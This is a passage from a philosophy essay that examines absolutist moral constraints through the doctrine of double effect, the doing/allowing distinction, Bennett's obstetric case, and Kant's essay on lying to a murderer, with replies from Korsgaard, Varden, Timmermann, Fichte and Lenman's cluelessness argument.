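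Nagel also warns against treating murder as merely the worst item on a list of bad events. If it were, one murder could be justified by preventing several others. Absolutists hold that people must "avoid murder at all costs, not that [they] prevent it at all costs". He denies that this view makes them concerned with their own moral purity.

Nagel's positive explanation is tentative. A rescuer who leaves one person in a burning building to reach several others can say to that person, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others." A torturer can't say anything similar to a prisoner whose fingernails he is pulling out. Nagel suggests that people who treat someone terribly owe a justification to that person, and not just to the world at large. He admits that a utilitarian would be willing to offer one, and would expect a reasonable victim to appreciate it. The critic can add that the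 people the torture would have saved deserve an explanation too. Nagel needs a reason why the prisoner's claim to one is stronger, and that depends on whether doing something to a person really differs from letting something happen to them.

### Intended and foreseen harm

Catholic moral theologians have tried to make the difference precise with the doctrine of double effect, which says that harm foreseen as a side effect may sometimes be permissible where the same harm intended as a means or end is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version, in which a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

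1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots who expect to kill the same number of civilians. A terror bomber kills them to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill people who live nearby. According to the doctrine, terror bombing is always wrong, but tactical bombing may be permissible if the military gain is large enough.

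Nagel's hard case is a government that bombs a village of a hundred people because its air force believes about twenty of them are guerrillas. The government calls the civilian deaths a regrettable side effect. One objection is that the pilots do not try to tell guerrillas from civilians, so killing everyone is their means of killing the guerrillas. A defender of the raid can answer that their means was to bomb the area where the guerrillas were, and the civilians happened to be there. A believer in double effect can still condemn the raid as disproportionate, but that is a judgement about outcomes. Nagel prefers to rely on the plain distinction between what people do to others and what merely happens to others as a result. He thinks it obvious that the pilots slaughter the villagers, and he is surely right, but he no longer tries to explain why.

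The same trouble arises on a smaller scale in a story that Philippa Foot (1967) retells in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Cave explorers are trapped by rising floodwater because their fat companion is stuck in the only exit. They have dynamite, and if they used it they might claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot thinks that believers in the doctrine would rightly reject this claim but would find it hard to say how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of it.

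In *Morality and Consequences* (1980), Jonathan Bennett proposes a test for what the pilots intend. He asks whether each would still have flown if he had believed that no civilians would die, and had also given up any belief about what their deaths would cause. The terror bomber would not, because without deaths the enemy's morale would not fall, but the tactical bomber would, because he would still have expected to destroy the factory. Bennett can't see why this difference should matter morally. Neither pilot wants the deaths for their own sake, and even the tactical bomber has reason to be glad at news of them, since they are evidence that his bombs hit their target.

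Bennett then shows that the test excludes too much from what a person intends. Strictly, the terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only long enough for everyone to believe they are dead and for the war to end sooner. If they all came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. So by this test he does not intend their deaths either, which is absurd.

Warren Quinn's repair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement, and whether harm comes to them partly because of this. The terror bomber does this whether or not he needs his victims to stay dead, and the explorers use the dynamite on the fat man himself, so Quinn's distinction avoids the problem of closeness in both cases. It is less helpful in the village case, where one can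 still dispute whether the pilots target everyone as a possible guerrilla or only the ground on which the guerrillas stand. Quinn also held that harm of this kind can be justified, but only by a greater benefit than other harm requires, so his version does not support absolutism.

Another reason for doubt is that judgements about intention may depend on moral judgements. Suppose a driver turns a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and towards a worker. Many people will say that the driver intended the worker's death, but they will not say so if the driver turned the trolley to save five lives. The death does not help the driver achieve either aim. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If that explains the difference here, their judgements about intention cannot be independent evidence for their moral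 judgements.

### The maxim as the relevant description

A Kantian can instead say that the relevant description of an act is the one in the maxim on which the person acts. A sniper who says that she only moved her finger describes her act truly, but not in the terms in which she decided to do it.

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Anscombe objected that Kant's test is useless until someone says which descriptions of an act may go into a maxim. With enough detail, almost anything seems to pass. Suppose Jonas, who has a scar on his left thumb, adopts the maxim that anyone with such a scar who needs money on the first Tuesday in May will make a false promise to get it. If everyone in those circumstances did so, there would be a few more lies each year, and people would still trust promises.

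Kantians answer that this is not really Jonas's maxim. He would also make the promise on a Wednesday, or if the scar healed. The details are true of his situation but play no part in his decision, so they don't belong in the principle he acts on. Kant thought that people are often wrong about their own maxims, so it is hard to check in practice which details belong, but this is a good reply to someone who adds details only to pass the test.

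It does not deal with people whose principles really are narrow. Suppose Jonas will make only one false promise in his life, for a loan so large that he will never need another. If this were a universal law, most lending would be unaffected, but lenders would know that anyone asking for so large a loan was lying, and would refuse. A narrower maxim destroys the trust of fewer lenders, but they still include the one Jonas needs, provided that lender can recognise the circumstances. Lenders can't do so if Jonas lies only when he secretly plans to emigrate. They would know that some borrowers were cheats, charge everyone a little more, and go on lending. That maxim seems to pass the universal law test, so a Kantian has to use the humanity formula to condemn it.

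Foreseen harm raises a deeper difficulty. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They wanted to earn a living, and nobody's death was part of their plan. If their maxim was to sell their stock to earn a living, everyone could act on it. Obviously their maxim ought to mention the poison. But the merchants could truthfully say that they would have been just as happy to sell good oil and that the poison played no part in their decision, which is exactly the reason for leaving out Jonas's scar.

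A Kantian needs a reason to include the poison and leave out the scar, and the natural reason is that the poison matters to the people who will eat the oil. Barbara Herman argued for something like this. In her view, people learn from their upbringing which features of a situation are morally important, and they use that knowledge to describe their acts before applying Kant's test. This seems a sensible account of how people deliberate. It also makes the charge that Kantians ignore outcomes even harder to defend, because nobody could write an adequate maxim for the merchants without thinking about what would happen to their customers. But if people must decide which results matter before they can describe the act, Kantians cannot treat the distinction between acts and results as neutral when they argue against consequentialists.

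### Doing and allowing

Foot once thought the arguments for double effect conclusive. By 1967 she thought a distinction between what people do and what they merely allow explained the same cases better. She compares a judge with the driver of a runaway tram. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. The driver can stay on a track where the tram will kill five workers, or steer onto one where it will kill one worker. Each can act so that one person dies instead of five, but most people think the driver should steer and the judge should not frame anyone.

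Foot explains this by separating negative duties (not to injure people) from positive duties (to help them). The driver will injure someone whichever track he takes, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge can help the five only by injuring one, and in general people have a stronger duty not to injure than to help. It would be wrong to murder someone even to get food for one's own starving children. Foot thinks there is something wrong with people in rich countries who let others starve, but she thinks it would be nonsense to treat this as being as bad as sending them poisoned food.

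A deontologist can still count lives. In another of Foot's cases, one patient needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others each need a fifth of it. The only question here is whom to help, and Foot says the doctors should save the five.

The distinction between doing and allowing has its own hard cases. Foot accepts that a man who starves his child to death murders the child as surely as if he had used poison, and most people would say that he killed the child, although he only failed to provide food. Cases where someone removes a barrier are harder still. Bennett imagines a vehicle rolling towards a cliff and John kicking away a rock that would have stopped it. Bennett reports that most people would say John *let* the vehicle go over, although he plainly did something.

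If a doctor switches off a patient's respirator, many people would say that she lets the patient die. If the patient's nephew sneaks in and presses the same switch to get his inheritance, they would say that he kills his uncle. Alexander and Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that would explain the difference. On that view, a person allows a death if she only removes a protection that she had provided earlier, and so returns the victim to some morally appropriate starting point. This doesn't cover the nephew, because he had provided no protection. But if moral judgements determine which starting point is appropriate, the line between doing and allowing depends partly on them too.

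### Bennett's obstetric case

Bennett made the most determined attack on the distinction in *Whatever the Consequences* (1966). He took a case from medical journals so that nobody could call it far-fetched. A woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the head of her unborn child. If he does not, he can deliver the child alive by Caesarean section after her death. Bennett's opponents, whom he calls conservatives, say that the surgeon must let her die. They argue that operating would kill an innocent human being, which is always wrong, whereas if he does not operate, her death is only a consequence of what he does.

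Bennett accepts that operating would be killing and that not operating would not be. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the child counts as an innocent human being. What he denies is that the difference between killing and not killing gives any reason against operating in this case. He goes through the things that lead people to count an event as part of an act or as a mere consequence, and gives these answers:

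| What people go by | Could it matter morally? | Does it differ between the two choices? |
|---|---|---|
| How confidently the agent expects the death | Yes | Not in most instances |
| How certain the death is | Yes | Not in most instances |
| Whether the agent aims at the death | Yes | No, the surgeon wants neither death |
| Whether the speaker already condemns the agent | It cannot support a verdict that it presupposes | Perhaps |
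| How immediately the death follows from the agent's movements | No | Yes |
| Whether the agent acts or refrains from acting | No | Yes |

The considerations that could support the conservative are the same on both sides, and Bennett thinks nobody would find the remaining differences important on reflection. The child's dying sooner after the surgeon moves, or closer to his hands, seems no reason to prefer the woman's death.

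Bennett analyses the difference between acting and refraining because many people will be less ready to dismiss it. Suppose Joe moves and a calf dies. If Joe killed the calf, relatively few of the other ways he might have moved would also have led to its death, whereas if he let it die, almost all of them would have. Bennett says this is the only difference left between killing and letting die once we set aside intention, certainty and immediacy.

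Bennett then argues that this distinction has no moral importance. If we heard that a man killed someone in the only way open to him, and then learned that there was a second way, and then a third, none of these corrections would make the killing seem any better. On Bennett's analysis, letting someone die is at the far end of the same scale, where almost any movement would have led to the death. He thinks that if each step along the scale is the wrong kind of thing to affect our moral judgment, so is the whole distance.

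Bennett can still explain why killing tends to be harder to defend than letting someone die. Someone tempted to kill could do many other things instead, and at least one of them will probably be acceptable. Someone who lets a person die could have prevented the death only by doing something fairly specific, and there may be a conclusive objection to doing that. But this is only a tendency, and in the obstetric case every alternative to killing the child involves letting the woman die.

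Conservatives may say that people need firm rules because they reason badly and selfishly when they judge each case afresh. Bennett agrees that this is a danger, but replies that an obstetrician could adopt a more specific rule in advance about when to operate. To show that even this rule was too risky, the conservative would have to compare the results of following it with those of following the general rule, and would be arguing like a consequentialist. Bennett concludes that an absolute ban on killing has no more to recommend it to an independent conscience than an absolute ban on leaving a bucket in a hallway.

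### Replies to Bennett

Healy (2007), in *Blogging avant la lettre*, reprints in full Anscombe's two-sentence published reply to Bennett. Anscombe takes Bennett to rely on the principle that if something results from a person's not doing one thing, it results from whatever they do instead. She writes that there may be a lot to be said for this principle, but "it does not seem right on the face of it".

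Her point is brief but good. If the obstetrician writes up his notes while the woman dies, she dies because he does not operate, not because he writes up his notes, since she would have died just the same if he had gone for a walk. When someone kills, by contrast, the death happens because of a particular thing they do. In his 1980 lectures, Bennett no longer needs the principle that Anscombe attacked. He distinguishes what happens because a person *did* something from what happens because they *did not*, and says that what matters in the second case is a fact about the person, not some other action. He still thinks the distinction has no moral weight.

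A case Bennett describes in those lectures creates more trouble for him. Henry is in a sealed room with metallic dust hanging in the air. If he stays still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, with terrible results. Any movement would prevent this. Since almost everything Henry could do would avert the disaster, Bennett has to classify his stillness with pushing a vehicle towards a cliff. He accepts this, and grants that Henry *lets* the dust fall. But then Bennett's distinction is not the one people have in mind when they distinguish doing from allowing, so even if he is right that his own has no moral importance, he could be wrong about theirs.

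Bennett tries to connect the two distinctions by arguing that letting someone die is a case of his "because they did not", with added features, such as knowledge, that could only make it worse. To do so, he sets aside the cases that the two distinctions classify differently, even though those cases would show which distinction matters to people.

Foot offers a reason why the difference should matter, which Bennett says is missing. She holds that people have a stronger duty not to interfere with one another than to help one another. Bennett would reply that this assumes what the conservative has to prove, and Foot does not say much about why negative duties should be stronger. Quinn tried to explain why in a 1989 paper on doing and allowing. He argued that a person's body and mind are parts of that person, who should therefore have the main say over what others may do to them. If others could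 kill someone whenever this would save more lives, that person's body would in effect belong to whoever could make best use of it.

Fiona Woollard developed a similar argument in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). She argues that for anything to belong to a person, there must be limits on how far others may impose on it, and the person must sometimes be free not to use it for others' benefit. A rule against doing harm sets those limits, and a permission to allow some harms protects that freedom. She also argues that whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm or allowing it depends partly on whose barrier it was, which helps to distinguish the nephew from someone who stops providing their own protection.

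Bennett would object that questions about ownership are moral questions, so this line cannot support a moral conclusion without circular reasoning. That objection seems too strict. One can know that a respirator belongs to a hospital, or a kidney to the person it is inside, before deciding whether taking it would be wrong. Woollard's argument depends on moral claims, but not on the one she is trying to establish.

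These replies may not help the conservative in Bennett's own example. The child is inside the woman's body, and if people should have the main say over their bodies, that seems to be a reason to let her decide about the operation. Quinn and Woollard also don't hold that the prohibition on doing harm is absolute. A person's claim to their own body may explain why nobody should kill them to save two others, but it doesn't follow that killing them to save thousands would also be wrong.

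## The lie to the murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Kant argued that nobody has a right to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. If the householder in his example answers truthfully and her friend is killed, he dies because the murderer decides to kill him. Much of the essay is about results, particularly who is responsible for them, though critics have treated it as proof that Kant did not care about results.

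### Constant's objection

Kant was replying to Benjamin Constant (1767–1830), a Swiss-French writer and politician. Constant had written that an unconditional duty to tell the truth "would make all society impossible". As evidence he cited "a German philosopher" who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend, whom he was chasing, had taken refuge in our house.

Constant did not want to give up the duty. He thought that when a true principle seems unworkable, people have missed a "middle principle" that shows how to apply it. For example, he thought people should have to obey only laws they helped to make. In a very small society everyone can help directly. A large society would fall apart if it tried this, but it can keep the principle by adding that people may take part through representatives. Constant proposed something similar for truthfulness:

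1. Every duty corresponds to somebody's right.
2. So people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it.
3. Nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.
4. So the householder does not owe the murderer the truth.

The third step in Constant's argument, that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, is too broad. An honest reference may keep an incompetent surgeon from getting a job, but the hospital is still entitled to it. Constant would do better to say that nobody has a right to a truth they would use to injure someone wrongfully. The murderer would then have no right to the truth, but the hospital would still have a right to an honest reference.

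Constant may not have had Kant in mind. His German translator, Karl Friedrich Cramer, said that he did, and Kant agreed that he had written something of the kind but could not remember where. Timmermann (2025) points out in the *Introduction* to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* that Kant had never defended this position in print. Ivashchenko (2026) argues in *Kant and the Lie as a Threat to Human Epistemic and Moral Autonomy* that Constant meant Johann David Michaelis, a Göttingen theologian who defended a strict duty of truthfulness in 1750.

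The example is much older than Kant. Augustine told of a bishop, Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers and told them he would neither lie nor betray him. Firmus kept to this under torture. Augustine also considered what to say if the pursuers ask whether the man is in a particular place and silence would give him away. He recommended saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." Kant ruled out such an answer by stipulating that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no.

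### Kant's argument for truthfulness

In his reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (8:425–430), Kant first objects to the phrase "a right to the truth". Taken literally, it would mean that someone could decide whether a statement is true, in the way that an owner decides what to do with property. People can only control whether they say what they believe, so the duty has to be one of truthfulness. He then argues roughly as follows:

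1. A lie does the murderer no wrong, because he has no right to force an answer.
2. But contracts depend on people being able to believe one another's declarations.
3. A liar does what she can to make declarations unbelievable, and so to deprive rights based on contracts of their force.
4. She therefore wrongs humanity in general, even if she wrongs nobody in particular.
5. Even one exception would make the law of contracts uncertain and useless.
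6. So people must be truthful in any statement they cannot avoid making, whatever harm this does to themselves or others.

Kant calls the wrong in the fourth step a formal wrong, in contrast to a material wrong, which violates the right of some individual.

The third step is hard to believe as a prediction, since one householder's lie to a murderer won't stop people from signing leases. Kant's wording, "so far as in me lies", suggests that he is concerned instead with what would follow if the law *permitted* such lies. But it isn't clear that much would follow. Timmermann's introduction quotes Adam Smith on a traveller who promises money to a highwayman to save his own life. Smith thought it would be ridiculous for a court to enforce the promise. Courts do refuse to enforce promises made under threats of violence, and people still make contracts. An exception for lies told under such threats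 would seem no more dangerous.

Timmermann, who spent nearly 25 years working on the essay, calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025). He says that Kant took it from Michaelis to have something to say to Constant.

Kant praises middle principles but denies that one is available here. He says they may define more closely how a principle applies, but may never make exceptions to it. This distinction does not help him much, because one can easily rewrite an exception as part of a definition. "Be truthful to everyone who is not threatening violence" binds everyone just as "be truthful to everyone" does. Kant has to show that the unqualified principle is the right one, and he can't do that by pointing out that the other is narrower.

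### Who answers for the results

Kant then supposes that the householder believes her friend is at home and says he is not, but he has slipped out unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says that the householder could justly be accused of causing the death, because if she had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. But if she tells the truth and her friend dies, Kant says, "public justice can find no fault with you".

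This follows from a rule about imputation, which means counting an act, or a result of an act, as someone's doing, for which they answer. Kant gives the rule in his general introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:227–228):

| What the person does | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Does what duty strictly requires | Does not answer for them | Does not answer for them |
| Does more than duty requires | Gets the credit | Kant does not say |
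| Fails to do more than duty requires | Does not answer for them | Does not answer for them |
| Does wrong | Kant does not say | Answers for them |

The rule gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. If a debtor repays a loan on the agreed day and the lender spends the money on drinking himself to death, the debtor is not to blame. If a burglar lights a candle to see by and burns the house down, he is responsible for the fire even if he only meant to take the silver, because he had no right to be there. Kant adds that blame for the results also depends on the agent's state of mind, so someone who acts in passion is less to blame than someone who acts coolly. A terrified householder would presumably be somewhat less to blame for this reason.

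Kant thinks the friend's death matters, and he wants to establish whose fault it is. If the householder tells the truth, Kant holds only the murderer responsible, but if her lie leads the murderer to her friend, Kant also holds her responsible.

But the rule cannot show that lying to the murderer is wrong, because it leads to that verdict only if we already assume it. If the householder instead has a strict duty to lie, then she does her duty by lying, and she is not to blame if the murderer happens to meet her friend in the street. If she tells the truth, she does wrong and is responsible for the death. If lying would be admirable but is not required, then under the rule she is not to blame for telling the truth, and the rule does not settle whether she is to blame if the lie goes badly. Constant could therefore accept everything in the table.

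Kant makes a related argument when he says that the truthful householder harms her friend but does not wrong him. He calls the harm an accident, though she can foresee it. He means that duty leaves her no alternative to telling the truth, so the harm does not result from her free choice. This argument too assumes that she has the duty.

Some of Kant's readers have looked for a better reason to hold liars responsible for the results of their lies. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, suggests that a person who appeals honestly to someone's reason leaves the next decision, and responsibility for it, to them. A liar tries to control what the other person will decide, so she becomes responsible for the results. Helga Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, gives a similar explanation. If a liar sends a stranger who asked for directions into a dangerous neighbourhood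 and he is robbed, she is partly responsible, even if she knew nothing about the robbers, because he acted on false information she gave him.

This account explains well why liars are responsible for what happens next, but it explains less convincingly why truthful people are not. A bank clerk who willingly tells a robber the alarm code leaves all his decisions to him, but nobody would say that her responsibility ended there. Varden thinks that the householder stays out of the affair by telling the truth. She would stay out of it if she could say nothing, but Kant stipulates that she must answer, and a truthful answer tells the murderer where to find his victim.

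The rule also makes legal liability depend heavily on luck. According to *Luck and the Imputation of Harm*, a later chapter of Timmermann's book, Kant holds that a lie that does no harm is not punishable as such, but that the law can hold the liar accountable if it happens to help the murderer. Two householders could tell the same lie for the same reason, and only the one whose friend had climbed out of the window could face a court. This is consistent with Kant's view that the worth of a good will does not depend on success, because legal liability is different from moral worth. But the case of the friend who slipped out is a poor argument against lying, because the unlucky householder chose no worse than the lucky one.

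### Korsgaard on lying to deceivers

Korsgaard thinks that Kant's principles lead to different conclusions about this case. On her reading, an act passes the universal law test if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone used it for that purpose. Most lies fail because nobody would believe them if everyone told them for the same purpose. But a murderer usually hides his intentions and assumes that the householder does not know them. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect an honest answer, because he would think the householder did not know he was one. The lie would still work, so the test permits it.

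The humanity formula is stricter. Korsgaard takes it to forbid treating people in ways to which they could not possibly agree, and nobody can agree to a deception while it is deceiving them. On this reading, the formula forbids every lie, including benevolent ones. She thinks this explains Kant's severity better than a love of rules does. He believed that people should decide for themselves what to do, and that lying to someone uses their reason as a tool.

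To deal with the conflict, Korsgaard borrows Rawls's idea of a two-level theory. The humanity formula describes how people should treat one another when everyone can be expected to behave decently. When living up to this ideal would make someone "a tool of evil", the ideal becomes a goal to work towards, and the universal law formula limits what they may do in the meantime. Korsgaard points out that Kant thought about war this way. He regarded peace as the highest political good but did not ask nations to let their enemies overrun them, and he drew up rules for fighting that would keep a later peace possible.

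On this view, the householder may lie, and Korsgaard thinks a person of good character would. Her friend needs help, and she owes it to herself not to let a murderer exploit her honesty. But the law should not punish her if she tells the truth, since the murder is still the murderer's crime.

Korsgaard considers a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria and give them money. Someone who sees through this could lie to him to get the money, and the universal law test would permit the lie for the same reason that it permits lying to the murderer. Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show this lie to be impermissible, though she finds no good reason to tell it. This is a serious problem for her argument, because most people think the murderer's purpose makes it acceptable to lie to him, but her argument depends on his methods.

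Pruss (2001), in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, objects that the argument does not cover murderers who don't hide their purpose. When the Gestapo asked whether there were Jews in a house, everyone knew why they were asking. If everybody lied to them, they would stop believing the answers, so the lie seems to fail the universal law test. Yet anyone who thinks it is right to lie to save a life will surely think so here.

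Timmermann's work on the history of the example makes this objection more serious. Neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, and Timmermann wants philosophers to drop the familiar picture of a caller politely enquiring on the doorstep. In eighteenth-century versions, the pursuer comes in with his sword drawn and his aim is obvious. He forces the householder to say yes or no by threatening to kill her too. Timmermann also asks why being frank about his intentions should give a murderer a better claim to the truth.

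Korsgaard had anticipated part of this. She says in a note that the householder should refuse to answer a murderer who is open about his purpose, but may lie if the murderer extorts an answer by force, because people may resist force with lies as well as with force. This exception covers the Gestapo case, and Kant's own example as Timmermann describes it. But it is hard to fit into her theory, since she also says that nobody may ever violate the universal law test, and Pruss has given a reason to think that this lie violates it.

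She could reply that it depends on what the householder is trying to achieve. If the householder wants the murderer to believe her and go away, she would fail in a world where everyone lied to murderers. But if she only wants to avoid telling him where her friend is, she would succeed even in that world, because he would learn nothing from her answer. This reply would make the lie permissible, but it relies heavily on a fine distinction between intentions, and one may doubt that the householder has to settle which one she has before she may save her friend.

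Pruss does not conclude that lying is permissible. He compares it to treason, because a liar invites someone's trust and betrays it at the same moment. But he thinks a fugitive does nothing wrong if she leaves footprints and a handkerchief on the left-hand road and then takes the right, because she deceives the murderer without asking him to trust her. He objects that Kant would have to condemn her, since she, like the liar, is trying to manipulate the murderer's decisions.

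This is a fair objection to Korsgaard's interpretation of the humanity formula, but perhaps not to Kant. Timmermann argues that Kant distinguished lying from deceiving and defined a lie by whether speakers say what they believe, not by whether they mean to mislead. Pruss's account of lying also seems weakest here, because the speaker has not invited trust from a man who demands an answer at swordpoint.

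### The essay as legal philosophy

Varden thinks readers have misread the essay as a work of ethics. Kant says there that he is discussing a duty of right, by which he means one that a state may enforce. He had already said elsewhere that lying does not usually violate anyone's rights, because words cannot take away what belongs to other people, who are free not to believe them (6:238). The main exceptions are defamation and fraud in making contracts. So Constant is mistaken if he thinks Kant gives the murderer a right to the truth.

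On Varden's reading, Kant is asking how a court should treat the householder. The court should not punish her for telling the truth, because otherwise anyone who ran into her house could impose on her a legal duty to lie to a dangerous man. But if she decides on her own to lie, she takes a risk with her friend's life, because he may have been counting on her to tell the truth and keep the murderer busy searching the house. If he comes to harm because of the lie, she has to answer for it.

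Varden shows how the verdict changes with what the two friends have agreed:

- The householder promises to lie for her friend but does not mean it, and then tells the murderer where he is. She is an accomplice, because she deceived her friend.
- She sincerely promises to lie, but panics and tells the truth. The court should not punish her, since nobody can have a legal right to another person's lie.
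- She lies as they agreed, but her friend runs out of the house anyway and is caught. He took that risk himself.

These are reasonable rules for a court, and they make the rule of imputation look much less strange. But they do not determine what the householder ought to do, because a law can spare frightened people who betray their friends even if they should not have done it.

On the legal reading, nobody owed Nazi officers the truth either. People generally have a duty not to lie to public officials, which might seem to give a Nazi officer a stronger claim to the truth than an ordinary murderer has. Varden replies that a state has authority only if it protects the freedom of everyone under it. The Nazi regime set out to destroy that freedom, so its officers represented no public authority.

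But in her entry on the essay for the *Kant Lexicon*, Varden says that Kant always regards lying as contrary to virtue, and that even someone who lies to save people from the Nazis commits a formal wrong. On this view, such heroes have to live with having done something they had no right to do. Many people who hid refugees may well have regretted that lying was necessary, but it seems wrong to say that they wronged humanity. If the wrong consists in undermining the conditions for lawful dealings between people, those conditions seem to have been gone already when the Gestapo came to the house.

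Timmermann agrees that the essay is about law but denies that this makes Kant less of an absolutist, because if lying is contrary to right, it is also morally impermissible. Kant also says in a footnote to the essay that untruthfulness violates a duty to oneself, which has nothing to do with contracts or courts. In the Doctrine of Virtue he calls lying the greatest violation of a person's duty to themselves as a moral being (6:429). *Kant and the right to lie* (2011) distinguishes this duty to oneself from the duty of right and notes that one lie may violate both.

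Other attempts to soften Kant's view are not much more convincing. Korsgaard quotes his lectures on ethics, where he says that if others would abuse my truthfulness and I cannot keep silent, "my lie is a weapon of defense". But these lectures date from the 1770s, and Timmermann argues that Kant later changed his mind. The Kant scholar H. J. Paton blamed the essay on Kant's bad temper at 73. That might explain why Kant took up Constant's challenge, but not why he says similar things about lying in the *Metaphysics of Morals*.

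Nisenbaum (2025) concludes in *Getting at the Root of Evil* that the ethical and legal readings leave the householder equally powerless. On the legal reading, a lie is wrong because people who deceive one another cannot form the common will on which a lawful society rests. Kant does not consider that the murderer has already rejected any such common will by setting out to kill someone.

Nisenbaum prefers the answer that J. G. Fichte (1762–1814) gave in his *System of Ethics* (1798). Fichte also forbids the lie, but his householder does not hand over her friend. She tells the murderer that she owes him no answer, that he seems to intend something evil, and that she will defend his victim unless he gives up his plan voluntarily. Fichte thought that evil comes from failing to reflect on one's duty, so she should try to make the murderer reflect. Fichte suspected that philosophers who recommend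 lying do so because they fear for their own lives.

Fichte's response is more attractive than telling the murderer that the friend is upstairs. It is brave, and it might sometimes work. But it changes the example, since Kant's householder has to say yes or no. Fichte is also unfair to people who lie. An unarmed householder may be willing to die for her friend and still see that, once she is dead, the murderer will go upstairs and kill him too.

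Sánchez Polo (2026), in *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, reports that Timmermann ends his book near this point. He suggests that a virtuous householder would not treat lying as a real option and would look for truthful ways to protect her friend, perhaps with a true remark that misleads the murderer. She should obviously make such a remark if there is one, but the case is difficult if she can't think of any.

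### Acting on what one can foresee

Many readers have found another argument in Kant's story about the friend who slips out. On this reading, nobody can be sure what will follow from a lie, so the householder should do what she knows to be right and let events take their course. The premise has some merit. Timmermann mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a lie about a man's whereabouts leads his enemies straight to him.

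But the householder can't be sure what will follow from the truth either. A consequentialist will tell her to compare the risks. Suppose she is 95% sure that her friend is still in the house, and estimates his chances of being killed like this:

| Her answer | If he is still in the house | If he has slipped out | Overall chance that he dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth as she believes it ("yes") | 90% | 10% | 86% |
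| The lie ("no") | 10% | 50% | 12% |

The overall risk to her friend is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 if she tells the truth and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12 if she lies. These figures already allow for both possibilities in Kant's story, that the neighbours arrive during the search and that the murderer meets her friend in the street. The lie is still much safer because these events are unlikely.

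More generally, if *p* is the probability that the friend is still in the house, his chance of dying is 0.1 + 0.8*p* if the householder tells the truth and 0.5 − 0.4*p* if she lies. On these figures, the lie is safer whenever *p* is more than one third. In Kant's example, *p* must be more than a half, because her "no" is a lie only if she believes her friend is at home.

The answer depends on the figures. Michaelis advised telling the murderer the truth because he would think it was a lie. A consequentialist should agree if the murderer really is that suspicious. But this advice depends on predicting what he will believe, so it cannot support a duty to tell the truth whatever happens. A consequentialist should also count any damage the lie does to trust between people, though a lie to a murderer is likely to do little.

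Uncertainty therefore gives the householder a reason to think carefully about results rather than ignore them. People accept this in other decisions. A surgeon, for example, does not refuse to operate just because the patient might recover without surgery.

### Effects in the distant future

The calculation stops with the friend's survival or death, but the effects of the lie do not. James Lenman made this the basis of a much more serious argument from uncertainty in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". If the householder saves her friend, he may have children, and they may have children of their own, none of whom would otherwise have existed. In a few centuries there could be thousands of them, and one might be a great doctor or a tyrant. The argument runs roughly like this:

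1. According to consequentialism, all the results of an act count, however distant they are.
2. Most of the results of saving or killing someone lie in the distant future, and nobody can foresee them.
3. The results that people can foresee are tiny in comparison.
4. So what people can foresee tells them almost nothing about which act is right.

If this is correct, consequentialists cannot say with any confidence that the householder should lie, or even that the murderer should not kill. Most people are quite sure that the murderer should not kill, so they seem to be judging the killing by something other than its total results.

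The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expected value. The householder has no more reason to think that her friend's descendants will do harm than that they will do good, and the same is true of whatever will happen if he dies. The distant future therefore adds the same amount to each side and leaves the difference between an 86% and a 12% chance of death unchanged. In a discussion under his *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), Richard Chappell rejects what he calls Lenman's "swamping principle", that huge unknown effects make small known ones count for nothing. He says people can be reasonably confident that killing strangers at random is bad in expectation, unless there is some special reason to think otherwise.

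An example may help show why this seems right. Suppose someone has to take one of two sealed envelopes. Each contains either a fortune or a ruinous debt, and a ten-pound note is pinned to the left one. The contents matter far more than the ten pounds, but they give no reason to prefer either envelope, so it makes sense to take the left.

Another participant in the discussion, a consequentialist whose confidence Lenman's paper had shaken, replied that Lenman attacks exactly this kind of confidence. Having no evidence about the contents of the envelopes is not the same as having evidence that the chances are equal. And even if it is reasonable to take the ten pounds, they seem to matter very little compared with what is in the envelopes, whereas people think the friend's life gives the householder a very strong reason to protect him, whatever happens in three hundred years.

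Consequentialists could avoid the problem by giving more weight to the near future, but they would give up much of the impartiality that attracts people to their view. It seems better for them to insist that a reason can be decisive even if it is small compared with everything that might happen. This is enough to guide the householder, who has no information about the distant future that favours either answer. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to build a dam. The government may have definite reasons to expect large distant effects, some good and some bad, and then it cannot assume that they cancel out.

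Lenman's argument might lead someone to reject consequentialism, but it would not lead them to accept Kant's view of lying. The distant effects of telling the murderer the truth are just as hard to foresee as those of lying to him. A deontologist like Ross, who allows one duty to outweigh another, can say the householder should lie without predicting the lie's distant effects.

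## The pacifist who will not fight

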